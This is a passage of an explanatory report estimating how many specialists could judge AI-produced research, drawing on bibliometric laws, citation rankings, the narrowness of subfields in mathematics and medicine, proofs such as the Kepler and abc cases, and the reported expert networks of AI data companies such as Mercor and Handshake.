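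| Basis | People who write half, in a field of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Price's rule | 316 |
| Lotka's law, limit of 3,904 papers | 1,300 |
| Lotka's law, limit of 346 papers | 4,300 |
| Share among Lotka's chemists | 8,800 |
| Share among Polish scientists | 10,000 |

Price's rule also gives different answers for the same people depending on how they are grouped, as the blog post *Price's law is not intensive* (2021) points out. If the 100,000 authors belong to ten fields of 10,000, the top group has 100 people in each field, or 1,000 in total. Glänzel and Schubert (1985), in *Price distribution. An exact formulation of Price's "square root law"*, derived a distribution that satisfies the rule exactly but found no evidence that it fits real publication data.

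Lotka's law does better, at least for people with few papers. Lotka predicted that 60.8% of authors would have one paper, and the actual figures were 57.9% for the chemists and 59.2% for a second group of 1,325 physicists. The law is less reliable for the most productive authors. Bensman and Smolinsky point out that Lotka excluded totals above 30 works when he fitted his line to the chemists, and that statisticians now distrust his fitting method. Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, refitted all the data and found that very productive chemists were rarer than the law implies. In his better-fitting version, the number of authors halves with every 40 additional papers, on top of the power-law decline.

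The exponent, which is 2 in Lotka's law, also varies. It is close to 2 among German researchers who study search engines and similar systems (*Scientometric Analysis of the German IR Community within TREC & CLEF* (2025)), about 2.4 in a Malaysian medical journal (*Publication productivity and citation analysis of the Medical Journal of Malaysia* (2013)) and 2.54 in South African heart research (*Lotka's Law and Authorship Distribution in Coronary Artery Disease Research* (2021)). It is 2.84 among 23,460 authors in artificial intelligence (*Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021)). At that value, 81% of authors have a single paper and 0.7% have ten or more, compared with 6.4% at an exponent of 2. Output is then much less concentrated, with about 26% of authors writing half of the papers.

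Higher exponents may partly reflect narrow data. A heart specialist with 80 papers counts as a one-time author in data from a journal that published only one of them. Coile also found that earlier researchers had tested Lotka's law incorrectly when they reported that it held in the history of technology and map librarianship. Of 164 authors in the history of technology, 76% had one article, far more than the law predicts.

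### The dispute over star performers

Some psychologists have argued that most jobs have a small group of stars. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) examined 198 datasets on 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For each dataset, they tested whether a bell curve or a Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed curve of the same family as Lotka's law, fit better. The Pareto distribution fit better in all 54 academic disciplines and in 31 of the 42 datasets on politicians.

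Top performers were far more common than a bell curve would predict. Among 25,006 agricultural researchers, it would predict about 35 with ten or more papers in leading journals, but there were 460. Among the 8,976 people who have served in the US House of Representatives, it would predict no more than 13 with over 13 terms, but there were 173.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that many such results come from how researchers measure performance. They argue that a fair measure must include everyone who does the job, cover a fixed period and compare similar jobs, among other conditions. When they used measures closer to these standards, a bell curve fitted better. The data on researchers fall short of the first condition, because O'Boyle and Aguinis counted only people with at least one paper in their field's top five journals. Supervisors'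 ratings would include everyone, but O'Boyle and Aguinis avoided them because employers often tell supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve. A bell curve in those ratings would therefore be weak evidence that performance itself follows one.

Aguinis later revised part of the original claim. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared how well seven curves fit 229 datasets. In 75% of them, the best fit was a curve that is lopsided but has fewer extreme performers than a Pareto distribution. Smolinsky's curve for the chemists is of this kind. The dispute leaves little doubt that output counts are very unequal, but it undermines the idea that a tiny elite does nearly everything. Beck and colleagues' objection matters more for oversight, because paper counts can be extremely lopsided even if the underlying skill is not.

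### The most-cited 2% of scientists

Citations are another way to define a top tier. Ioannidis, Boyack and Baas (2020), in *Updated science-wide author databases of standardized citation indicators*, describe public lists of highly cited scientists that they have since updated every year. The September 2025 release sorts scientists into 22 fields and 174 subfields, with one list for whole careers and another for a single recent year (University of Colombo, *Top Scientists Update Science-Wide Author Databases with Standardized Citation Indicators*). The lists include scientists in the top 100,000 overall or the top 2% of a subfield (University College Dublin, *UCD has 168 of world's all-time top cited scientific authors*, 2024).

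The ranking uses a composite score that adds up six measures:

- total citations
- the h-index, the largest number h such that a person has h papers with at least h citations each
- a version of the h-index that adjusts for the number of coauthors
- citations to papers the person wrote alone
- citations to papers as sole or first author
- citations to papers as sole, first or last author

Each measure gives between 0 and 1 point, on a logarithmic scale:

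points = ln(1 + person's value) ÷ ln(1 + highest value of anyone)

If the most-cited scientist had 300,000 citations, someone with 1% as many, or 3,000, would still get 0.63 points for that measure. The logarithm keeps one very large number from deciding the ranking, so a scientist needs reasonable results on most of the six measures. The number of papers does not count directly (ECEBM, *Stanford University Names World's Top 2% Scientists, 2025*, 2025). Counting first and last authorship separately rewards people who probably led the work, but mathematics papers usually list authors alphabetically, so being named first may not show who led.

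The 2% refers to scientists with at least five papers, so we can roughly estimate the list's size in three fields. Two percent of the earlier author counts is 20,000 to 30,000 people in biology and 10,000 to 16,000 in chemistry. In mathematics, the earlier Scopus count of 59,121 OECD authors with at least three papers scales up to about 189,000 worldwide (÷ 0.71 ÷ 0.44). Two percent of that is about 3,800, but the list probably has fewer mathematicians because it requires five papers. The career-long list includes people who have died, and the top-100,000 rule adds some people in heavily cited fields.

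The lists also contain mistakes from Scopus, because Ioannidis and his colleagues use its author profiles unaltered, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Updated science wide author databases* (2024). A scientist whose papers are split between two profiles could miss the list. Franceschet notes that the h-index puts newcomers at a disadvantage and never falls, even if a person stopped doing research twenty years ago. The single-year list solves neither problem, because it ranks people by the citations they received in that year, and old papers can still receive many.

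### Whether productive researchers are better judges

The best argument for relying on the top tier is that people with long experience remember what has failed. If an AI system proposes treating a disease by blocking a certain enzyme, a chemist who has worked on that enzyme for 25 years may remember three similar compounds that worked in cells and then failed in animals, including one that nobody wrote up properly. A newcomer could check every step of the proposal and still not know this. Memory matters even more in judging whether a result is important.

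But the number of papers is a crude measure of experience. Price reports that authors differ less in how fast they publish than in how many years they keep publishing. High output may therefore be a fair sign of a long career, but it is weak evidence that a 60-year-old with 50 papers is a better judge than a 35-year-old with 15. Someone who has published steadily for decades may have stopped following the newest methods.

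Luck can produce very unequal output even among people of equal ability. Price illustrates this with a game in which each player starts with an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. Drawing red is a success, and the player puts the ball back with another red one, which makes the next success more likely. Drawing black ends the game. Half of the players fail on the first draw, a third of those left fail on the second, and so on. Of 100,000 players, about 990 would have at least 100 successes (100,000 ÷ 101). In research, an early success can similarly bring a grant, which pays for staff, who produce more papers.

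The model does not prove that real careers work this way. Joo and colleagues think most of the inequality in their data arises because some people consistently add to their output faster than others, which could reflect ability or better resources. The difference between ability and resources is crucial for judging research, but paper counts cannot show which is responsible.

Team size also distorts the count. Lotka credited joint papers only to the senior author, and he noted that Abderhalden's 346 works were not really one person's work. Laboratory heads still get credit for their students' papers, but the student who ran an experiment could be the better judge of whether it went wrong.

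Judging can also be much easier than producing. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 is correct. Many mathematicians who could never have found a proof can follow it line by line. This argument is weaker when the answer is subtly wrong, because finding the mistake may take as much insight as writing a correct proof. Checking that a result is correct also does little to show whether it matters.

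### Cutting at 1%, 5% or 20%

The table applies three cuts to the earlier worldwide ranges. The totals for biology and chemistry cover researchers with doctorates, and those for mathematics cover established researchers.

| Field | Total | Top 1% | Top 5% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 382,000 to 1.1 million | 3,800 to 11,000 | 19,000 to 55,000 | 76,000 to 220,000 |
| Chemistry | 116,000 to 504,000 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 5,800 to 25,000 | 23,000 to 101,000 |
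| All mathematics | 50,000 to 120,000 | 500 to 1,200 | 2,500 to 6,000 | 10,000 to 24,000 |
| Pure mathematics | 15,000 to 48,000 | 150 to 480 | 750 to 2,400 | 3,000 to 9,600 |

Counting the top 20% instead of the top 1% makes the pool 20 times larger, while the uncertainty in the total for mathematics is only a factor of 2.4. The pool also depends on which group the percentage is applied to. The top 1% of the 1.3 million authors in MathSciNet is 13,000 people, at least ten times as many as the top 1% of established mathematicians. Most lawyers and programmers rarely publish research, so they can't be ranked by research output in this way.

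Even if productive researchers are much better judges on average, most good judges may be outside the top tier. The next table uses invented shares for a field of 100,000 and ignores specialisation.

| Rank by output | People | Share able to judge frontier work | Able judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Next 4% | 4,000 | 50% | 2,000 |
| Next 15% | 15,000 | 20% | 3,000 |
| Remaining 80% | 80,000 | 5% | 4,000 |

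The top 1% supplies only 900 of the 9,900 able judges (9%), and the top 20% supplies 5,900 (60%). But almost anyone in the top 1% would be an able judge, while a developer would need to test about 20 people from the bottom group to find one. High output is therefore more useful for finding a few reliable judges quickly than for estimating how many exist.

A cutoff near the top 20% seems more reasonable than the top 1% for checking whether work is correct. A stricter cutoff may make sense for deciding what matters, but nobody has measured where either should be. Mathematicians already use a fairly loose standard for a related job. MathSciNet has 27,000 volunteer reviewers, equal to between 23% and 54% of the estimated number of established mathematicians, though checking a new proof in full is harder than writing a MathSciNet review.

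## How specialisation divides a field into small judging pools

Mathematics has perhaps 50,000 to 120,000 established researchers, but only about 50 of them may know the topic of a particular new result in number theory and be free to judge it. In medicine, the United States has more than a million board-certified specialists, but only 180 hold an active certificate in neurodevelopmental disabilities. Pools this small are hard to measure, because subfields differ in size and many experts work in several. Specialists from neighbouring subfields can often learn a topic well enough to judge work in it, but doing so for the most difficult proofs has taken teams of experts more than a year.

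### From all of mathematics to one topic

Mathematical Reviews and zbMATH's *Mathematics Subject Classification 2020 (MSC2020)*, the subject list shared by zbMATH Open and MathSciNet, divides mathematics into 63 broad areas, 529 topics within them and 6,022 fine codes. If established mathematicians were spread evenly, each area would have about 790 to 1,900 of them, each topic 95 to 230 and each fine code 8 to 20.

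Data on real authors give a better estimate for number theory, one of the 63 areas. Agustín-Aquino sampled 401 MathSciNet authors, and number theory was the main area of 7 of them (1.75%). The table starts from the 617,000 authors in the part of the database the sample covers.

| Step | Share kept | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Authors in the sampled part of MathSciNet | | 617,000 |
| Number theory is their main area | 1.75% | 10,800 |
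| Ten or more papers | 24% | 2,590 |
| Still active | 50% | 1,300 |
| In the right topic | 5% | 65 |
| No conflict of interest | 80% | 52 |

Number theory has about 20 topics, such as equations in whole numbers, so each would have 5% of the field's researchers if they were split equally. The 50% share of people still active is the same guess as in the earlier estimate for all of mathematics.

The 80% is also a guess. Journals usually avoid referees who are recent coauthors, former students or close colleagues of the author. A tenth of the authors in the sample have 20 or more coauthors, so excluding a well-connected author's contacts could easily remove 13 of the 65 people in a topic. An AI company that produced the result would instead have to avoid judges who have a stake in the company or work for a competitor.

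The true figure could easily be half or double the estimate of 52, because the sample included only 7 number theorists. Their true share could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 3.6%, which gives 21 to 107 people. Including the newer authors whom the sample missed would raise the estimate to about 76. A recruiter would still have to approach suitable people by name, since most number theorists work on something else.

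Dividing further, by fine code, would leave four or five people per code, but many of these codes are narrower than a person's expertise. The previous version of the list had three codes called "Flow control and optimization", for three kinds of fluid. Someone who knows one of these subjects could probably judge a lot of work in the others. Other codes cover textbooks, history or conference proceedings, which are not research topics.

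### Two small medical subspecialties

Medical boards in the United States certify doctors in 38 specialties and 89 subspecialties (American Board of Medical Specialties [ABMS], 2025). On 30 June 2026, ABMS counted 1,020,705 people with an active certificate, an average of about 8,000 for each of the 127 fields. Some fields are far smaller. The table takes end-of-2025 counts from *Certifications*, by the American Board of Psychiatry and Neurology (ABPN), and multiplies them by two of the earlier shares of US doctors who do research.

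| Field | Active certificates | More than a tenth of time on research (2.3%) | Any research (14%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatry | 42,509 | 978 | 5,951 |
| Brain injury medicine | 251 | 6 | 35 |
| Neurodevelopmental disabilities | 180 | 4 | 25 |

The figures in the research columns are probably too low for the two subspecialties, because doctors who train longer in a narrow field are more likely to work at a university hospital. But if a quarter of the doctors certified in neurodevelopmental disabilities did serious research, there would still be only 45 such researchers. Their field includes conditions as different as cerebral palsy and autism, so even fewer could judge a new treatment for either one.

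Counts of certificates also leave out people who have the right knowledge. The 251 doctors certified in brain injury medicine are all psychiatrists or neurologists, because the table excludes those certified in the same subspecialty by the board for physical medicine and rehabilitation. Many of the 2,910 doctors with an active certificate in child neurology treat children with developmental disabilities. All of these figures are for one country.

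Excluding inactive specialists shrinks the pool far more in some fields than in others. ABPN has awarded 384 certificates in neurodevelopmental disabilities, of which 47% are active. In internal medicine, 301,534 of the 369,061 doctors ever certified (82%) remain in the board's current population, according to ABIM's *Internal Medicine Diplomate Report 2026* (2026). A lapsed subspecialty certificate does not always mean lost expertise, because some doctors may still see the same kinds of patients after it lapses.

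### Unequal subfields and experts who cover several

Dividing specialists equally among areas is misleading because they are not spread evenly. In Agustín-Aquino's sample, 8.5% of authors work mainly in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, compared with 1.25% in operator theory. Most of the 63 areas have less than 1% each.

Topics within an area must vary too. Suppose 5 of the 20 topics in number theory have 160 active researchers each and the other 15 have 33 each. The average topic still has about 65 people, but a typical researcher works in a larger one:

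(800 people × 160 + 500 people × 33) ÷ 1,300 ≈ 111

If AI companies produced results in proportion to the number of people in each topic, the average result would have a pool of about 111 potential judges, before excluding those with conflicts of interest. A result in one of the smaller topics would have only 33.

Overlap between subfields makes the pools larger. Among sampled authors with more than one paper, 35% have published in a single area, 24% in two and 40% in three or more. The average is about three areas, up from a little over two in Grossman's earlier data (counting "6 to 10" as 8 and "11 or more" as 12). Counting people in every area where they have published would therefore make the average pool about three times as large as counting them only in their main area, but this overstates the number of qualified judges, because a statistician who analysed data for one biology paper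 would count as a specialist in both fields. The classification also overlaps, since one paper may involve several areas, as Mathematical Reviews and zbMATH (2020) explain.

In medicine, about 274,000 US specialists (27%) hold at least two active certificates. Counting certificates therefore gives about 1.34 million, 31% more than the number of people. The overlap varies widely by field. About 77% of colon and rectal surgeons also have a certificate from another board, usually because they trained in general surgery first, but only 0.3% of orthopaedic surgeons do.

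A specialist who belongs to three pools has to divide one working week among them. If AI companies released results in all three subfields at once, each pool would look large enough on its own, but some of the same people would be counted in all three.

### Communities of about a hundred

Historians of science have long suggested that research happens in small groups, which Price called "invisible colleges" in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). The members work in many places but send each other drafts, attend the same small meetings and visit each other's laboratories. Price thought such a group would have about a hundred members, because a scientist can follow the work of roughly that many colleagues.

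Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, gave a similar figure in the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Going by impression rather than a count, he suggested that the communities that produce and validate scientific knowledge have perhaps a hundred members, and sometimes far fewer. He proposed identifying them by looking at who attends specialised conferences, who receives drafts before publication and who cites whom. He expected the most able scientists to belong to several communities.

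The early studies give his estimate some support. In 1966 Price and Donald Beaver studied nearly 600 scientists who exchanged unpublished papers on how cells produce energy. They found a small, very active core and many other people who collaborated on a paper or two and then disappeared. In *Invisible Colleges* (1972), the sociologist Diana Crane studied roughly a hundred mathematicians who worked on finite groups and about 200 researchers interested in how farmers adopt new methods. In both fields, a few productive people linked most of the others.

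These studies are more than fifty years old, and the size of a community depends on where the researcher draws its boundary. The estimate of 65 active number theorists per topic is close to Kuhn's figure but supports it only weakly, because the editors of the subject list chose the number of topics.

### Three proofs that few people could judge

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998, consisting of a long text and three major pieces of computer code, according to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009). The *Annals of Mathematics* asked about a dozen referees to check it. After several years they were 99% certain the proof was right, but had run out of energy and could not certify all of it. The full proof did not appear until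 2006 because the referees had such difficulty verifying it, according to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015).

In this case the journal did find qualified people, but they lacked the time and stamina to check a huge computer calculation by reading it. Hales then led a project to write the proof in a form that a computer could check. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the project took about 20 work-years. At 1,800 hours a year, that is about 36,000 hours.

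The abc conjecture has been harder to settle. It concerns sums a + b = c in which the three positive whole numbers share no prime factor. The conjecture is that, for any ε above 0, only finitely many such sums have c greater than d^(1+ε), where d is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. In 1 + 8 = 9, for example, the primes are 2 and 3, so d is 6, which is less than c.

In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, based on a large theory he had developed himself. A few months later, O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that an author has to convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to work out what the author means. In 2018, two leading number theorists, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, concluded that a crucial step fails. Mochizuki rejects their criticism. The mathematician Kirti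 Joshi argues that Mochizuki's work has a gap at its foundation, but that Joshi's own broader theory can fill it.

Mochizuki (2026) writes in *On the Formalization of IUT* that so few people have studied inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT) because mathematicians will not put in the time unless they are confident that it is correct. In his view, they cannot become confident without studying it in detail.

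One team that has tried began work in earnest in September 2024, with five core members and about seven students and younger researchers, according to ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026). They held intensive meetings in four countries and spent more than a year learning the theory so that they could write it in Lean. If all twelve gave a quarter of their time for a year and a half, that is 4.5 work-years (12 × 1.5 × 0.25). In March 2026 they could state precisely where they were stuck, but not whether the gap was in the proof or in their own understanding.

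The team's experience also shows that excluding people with a conflict of interest can remove needed expertise. Yuichiro Hoshi, the core member who explained the theory to the others, works at the same institute as Mochizuki and on Mochizuki's own attempt to write the theory in Lean. A strict rule would have excluded him, even though he knew the theory better than anyone else on the team.

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists every basic building block of finite symmetry, was difficult to check mainly because of its length. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), about 100 mathematicians wrote the proof in more than 500 articles, totalling roughly 15,000 pages. The average contributor therefore wrote about 1% of it. At ten pages a day, a specialist would need 1,500 working days, or more than six years, to check it all.

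Daniel Gorenstein, who had led much of the work, announced in 1983 that the classification was complete. But an important part was missing, and mathematicians filled that gap only in 2004, with a 1,221-page proof, according to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026). By then some of the original authors had died, so readers could no longer ask them about their articles.

In October 2026 the company Axiom released a Lean version of the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which dozens of AI agents had written in 24 days under the direction of its mathematicians and engineers. Formalising just one part, the Feit–Thompson theorem, had earlier taken 15 people six years, according to 韩 (2026) in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where its proof had to depart from the published one. The most serious was a flawed argument for the Unbalanced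 Group Theorem, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The classification was right, but specialists had relied on the flawed argument for decades, and when few people can check something, others may have little choice but to trust them.

### Learning a neighbouring topic

These pools would all be larger if they included people who could learn the topic. If each topic in number theory had four closely related topics of the same size, for example, including their specialists would raise the pool from 52 people to 260.

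How long specialists need to prepare to judge work outside their specialty depends on how far it is from their own. A specialist in one kind of fluid may need an afternoon to get used to another. Mochizuki's theory is at the other extreme. Many experts in related subjects attended a 2015 workshop on it in Oxford, and Kiran Kedlaya, now a member of the Lean team, recalls that it was enlightening but did not lead to a breakthrough. In medicine, a subspecialty usually takes one to three years of extra training in the United States, but that training prepares doctors to treat patients. Judging a single study should take much less preparation.

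Suppose a specialist needs 100 hours to learn an ordinary neighbouring topic and another 20 to judge each result. At 50 hours a year, the first two years would go entirely to learning. The first result would take 120 hours, six times as long as a judge who already knew the topic would need. If the same person judged ten results, the average would fall to 30 hours each ((100 + 10 × 20) ÷ 10). Training specialists from neighbouring topics therefore makes sense when AI systems produce a steady stream of results in a topic, but it is an inefficient way to check just one.

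Newcomers are less likely than established specialists to be friends or rivals of the people whose work they judge. They may also question an argument that everyone in the subfield has long accepted. But they will often need help from an insider, as the Lean team did from Hoshi, which takes up some of the insider's time as well.

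## Expert networks reported by AI data companies

AI data companies recruit professionals, usually as freelancers paid by the hour, to write and grade the material that AI developers use to train and test their models. Some report very large networks. Mercor, one of the best known, says it has more than five million experts, but its payments to contractors in the first half of 2026 would have covered less than an hour of work from each. About 30,000 people seem to work for it at any one time, and some of its jobs are open to people well below research level.

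### What the experts do

Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI* describes the product as a mixture of questions for AI models, ideal answers, marking rubrics and corrections to a model's best attempts. Alice Chiao, an emergency doctor who works for Mercor, types in cases that puzzled her in practice, looks for where the model goes wrong and writes a better answer. Some jobs are much closer to research. In *Mathematics Domain Expert*, an advertisement on jobRxiv, Mercor seeks senior mathematicians to review a model's reasoning, write reference proofs and design tests that show whether the model is really improving.

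Handshake, which began as a job site for students, also builds simulated workplaces for AI models. If a model cannot do a petroleum engineer's job, Handshake finds someone who has done it, recreates the files and software that person used, and writes tasks with marking criteria, according to Huxiu's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026). The company has to create a record of the work because petroleum engineers, unlike programmers, have not left a detailed one online.

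Projects are often short and urgent. Matt Fitzpatrick, who runs the data company Invisible Technologies, told Fast Company that a client might want 50 experts in computational biology overnight and usable data within a week. A company that promises this has good reason to register far more people than it can employ at once.

### What the reported totals count

Network sizes can include people who have never done any work, so the table separates the figures by the group they probably describe. All the figures are the companies' own claims or come from press reports that appear to rely on the companies.

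| Company | Date | Figure or wording | Group it probably describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | 2024 | 300,000 | Vetted |
| Mercor | August 2026 | "30,000 contractors" | Working now |
| Mercor | November 2026 | "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" | Registered, despite the wording |
| Handshake | April 2026 | "community of 100k+" | Accepted for AI work, or ever paid for it |
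| Handshake | September 2026 | 30 million users | Registered, for any kind of job |
| micro1 | September 2025 | "engaged thousands of experts" | Ever paid |
| micro1 | September 2025 | "over 500,000 AI-led interviews" | Interviews, so one person may count twice |

The five million figure comes from *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) by Mercor's chief executive, Foody. His wording suggests that all five million people earn money, but *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Those contractors make up 0.6% of the network (30,000 ÷ 5 million). The gap may arise because Mercor pays some applicants to take a short test, so people who took the test but never got a project might count as "getting paid".

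The network may also include people who never looked for AI work. Mercor began by selling an AI hiring tool, and by February 2025 it had helped employers evaluate over 468,000 applicants, according to Contrary Research. Sacra's *LinkedIn for data labelers* gives a figure of 300,000 vetted people from the same early period. If the five million figure continues these counts, the network has grown more than tenfold in under two years. The number of people working may hardly have changed, since Mercor told Fast Company in late 2025 that it had signed more than 30,000 experts.

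Handshake's largest figure covers its whole career network, which consists mostly of students and recent graduates. Handshake's job advertisement *AI PhD Student Researcher* puts the network at 20 million, Josh Bersin's *Handshake Acquires Uplimit* at more than 25 million, and Huxiu's article at 30 million. The "100k+" figure is more relevant, but it comes from a third-party copy of a Handshake web page. The same copy gives total payments of $100 million, or about $1,000 per person. Handshake's projects paid about $65 to $80 an hour in 2025, according to Howard University's *Graduate Employer of the Month*, so the average member had done about 14 hours of work ($1,000 ÷ $72.50).

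The two micro1 figures come from a company press release carried by EIN News. If "thousands" means 5,000, micro1 had engaged one expert for every hundred interviews.

Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing are harder to compare, because the information below includes no recent count of their specialists. Surge AI describes some of its contributors on its website, including Supreme Court litigators and Olympic athletes, but not how many people it has in a field such as chemistry. Turing started by matching programmers with employers and has advertised a pool of several million. In 2023, the press reported that Remotasks, a labelling site owned by Scale AI, had roughly 240,000 workers, but much of their work was simple, such as marking objects in photographs.

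### Testing Mercor's total against its payments

Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to reporting by The Information that 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, summarises. Mercor told Fast Company that its average pay was above $85 an hour, so $90 is a reasonable assumption:

$614 million × 2/3 ≈ $409 million

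$409 million ÷ $90 ≈ 4.5 million hours

A full-time person works about 900 hours in six months, so the total hours equal the work of about 5,050 full-time people. Spread over five million people, they average about 55 minutes each.

The average may have changed since 2025, but no plausible rate makes the five million look like a workforce.

| Average hourly pay | Hours in six months | FTE | Time per network member |
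|---|---|---|---|
| $55 | 7.4 million | 8,300 | 89 minutes |
| $90 | 4.5 million | 5,050 | 55 minutes |
| $150 | 2.7 million | 3,030 | 33 minutes |

The $55 rate is the midpoint of the range in Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a listing for master's students or people with a bachelor's degree and two or three years' experience. The $150 rate is closer to the $160 to $185 an hour that Mercor offered Irish general practitioners. The network was probably smaller in the first half of the year than in November. If it had 2.5 million people then, the middle estimate would double to 109 minutes.

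The $409 million works out at about $2.3 million a day over 181 days, which is consistent with a Bloomberg report of more than $2 million a day, cited in Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*. The higher August figure of $4 million is also consistent with reported revenue. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June, and two-thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day.

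Based on the August figures, the 30,000 contractors would each earn an average of $133 a day, which at $90 an hour is about an hour and a half of work a day, or ten hours a week. This is plausible, since Mercor's generalist listing asks for 10 to 20 hours a week. More than 30,000 people must work at some point in a year, because projects end and contractors leave. If the average contractor stayed for three months, about 120,000 people would have worked over a year, still only 2.4% of the network.

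Most people in Mercor's network presumably signed up because they wanted to work, and their hours are limited by how much work AI developers buy, so the 99.4% figure should not be read as the share who are unwilling. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026, across all the platforms it tracks. Even if each role had room for 50 people, there would be about 200,000 places, far fewer than the number of people registered. In a subfield with only 50 suitable specialists, the limit is more likely to be whether any of them wants the job.

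Mercor's five million is also implausible as a count of specialists. The earlier ranges for researchers in biology, chemistry and mathematics total 0.55 to 1.7 million people worldwide, so the network is three to nine times as large as the three groups combined. It also covers other professions, including law, finance and medicine, but Mercor has advertised for recreation workers too. The company does not disclose what share of its network or its hours comes from research-level specialists. If they did a tenth of the work in early 2026, they contributed about 500 FTE across all fields.

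### People on several platforms

Adding up network sizes would count many people more than once. If three companies each report 1,000 chemists and every chemist has joined two of the three, there are 1,500 chemists, not 3,000. No company publishes a list of its members, so outsiders can't measure the actual overlap.

The overlap between companies' networks is probably large, because joining several platforms is easy and can help experts find much higher pay. AITraining.jobs found that in law, medicine and finance, Surge AI advertised $300 an hour for roles open to US residents, more than twelve times the $24 advertised by another company, Volga Partners. Recruiters also share experts. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of professional tasks for testing AI models, used experts who registered directly, came through referrals or were supplied by other vendors.

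An AI developer can become overconfident about its data when the same specialists work for more than one data company. Fast Company reports that developers often buy similar material from several data companies and compare the results. In a small subfield, the same specialist might have written both versions, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that the answer is right.

Adding up paid hours across platforms is safer than adding up people, because a headcount would count a specialist who works on two platforms twice. The next table uses the latest annual revenue figures. For micro1, the revenue is an outside estimate from Sacra's *micro1*, and the share paid to experts is assumed to be the same as Mercor's.

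| Company | Annual revenue | Share paid to experts | Average hourly pay | Hours a year | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion (June 2026) | 67% | $90 | 14.8 million | 8,200 |
| Handshake's AI business | $1 billion (August 2026) | 65% | $72.50 | 9.0 million | 5,000 |
| micro1 | $1 billion (October 2026) | 67% | $100 | 6.7 million | 3,700 |

Together that is about 30 million hours a year, or 17,000 FTE. Because these are annual rates during rapid growth, actual hours in 2026 will be lower. By Sacra's estimate, micro1's revenue doubled between August and October alone. Surge AI, which had over $1 billion in annual revenue in 2025, would add several thousand more FTE if it pays out a similar share. The hourly rates are also uncertain. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that platforms are recruiting specialists at $100 an hour or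 more. If average pay has risen to that level everywhere, the three companies account for about 26.5 million hours.

### How companies check credentials

Checks on applicants vary with the job. For Mercor's generalist role, applicants send a CV, talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and take the short paid test. The data companies that supplied 49 experts for *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) tested candidates' skills, interviewed them to assess their knowledge of their field, checked that they could write clearly, and reviewed their former employers and seniority. *Xpertbench* required at least three years' experience, an examination in the expert's subject and a trial task with the same instructions as the real work.

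Handshake tells universities that most roles in its MOVE programme require a master's degree, a doctorate or a postdoc, and that it selects people based on their academic background and knowledge of the field. However, its *Introduction to the MOVE Program* says that bachelor's students can also join and that some projects are general. Membership is therefore weak evidence of research-level ability, even if Handshake checks every applicant's identity and degree correctly.

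These methods work best for established knowledge. An AI interviewer can ask a tax lawyer about settled rules and compare her answers with a textbook. Testing whether someone could spot a subtle mistake in a new proof is much harder, because the company would first need such a proof and someone who already knew where the mistake was. An applicant might also use an AI model to answer a remote test. A trial task that another specialist marks is better evidence, but marking it takes some of that specialist's time.

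Researchers' best evidence of expertise is often their published work. USC Viterbi's *Handshake Opportunity* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Handshake was looking for a small group of senior academics to judge how well an AI model read and summarised their own papers. Authorship is easy to check and is the qualification this task needs, but it limits each paper to a handful of possible judges, however many people are in Handshake's network.

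### When only named people will do

Osvald Nitski, a product manager at Mercor, told Fast Company that his company is "now sometimes sourcing named individuals" because so few people in the world meet the standard for some projects. The standard has also risen for more ordinary work, with software engineers now needing experience in an unusual programming language or very strong scores in coding competitions.

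For such projects, a large network helps only if the right people are in it. The earlier estimate for one topic in number theory was about 52 available specialists. A recruiter without a network could find most of their names in an afternoon by looking at who has published on the topic, but persuading them to take part is harder. Surge AI has paid some experts as much as $500 an hour, and at that rate a professor would earn $25,000 for 50 hours of work. Some will decline whatever the pay, perhaps because they are on sabbatical, have a new baby or dislike AI companies.

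A list of five million people does not raise the number of available number theorists above 52, but data companies can still help by handling contracts, payment and software. They also have large pools of people for work that thousands can judge. For example, *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of AI models on professional tasks, drew all 256 of its experts from Mercor's marketplace.

### micro1's evidence that evaluators are scarce

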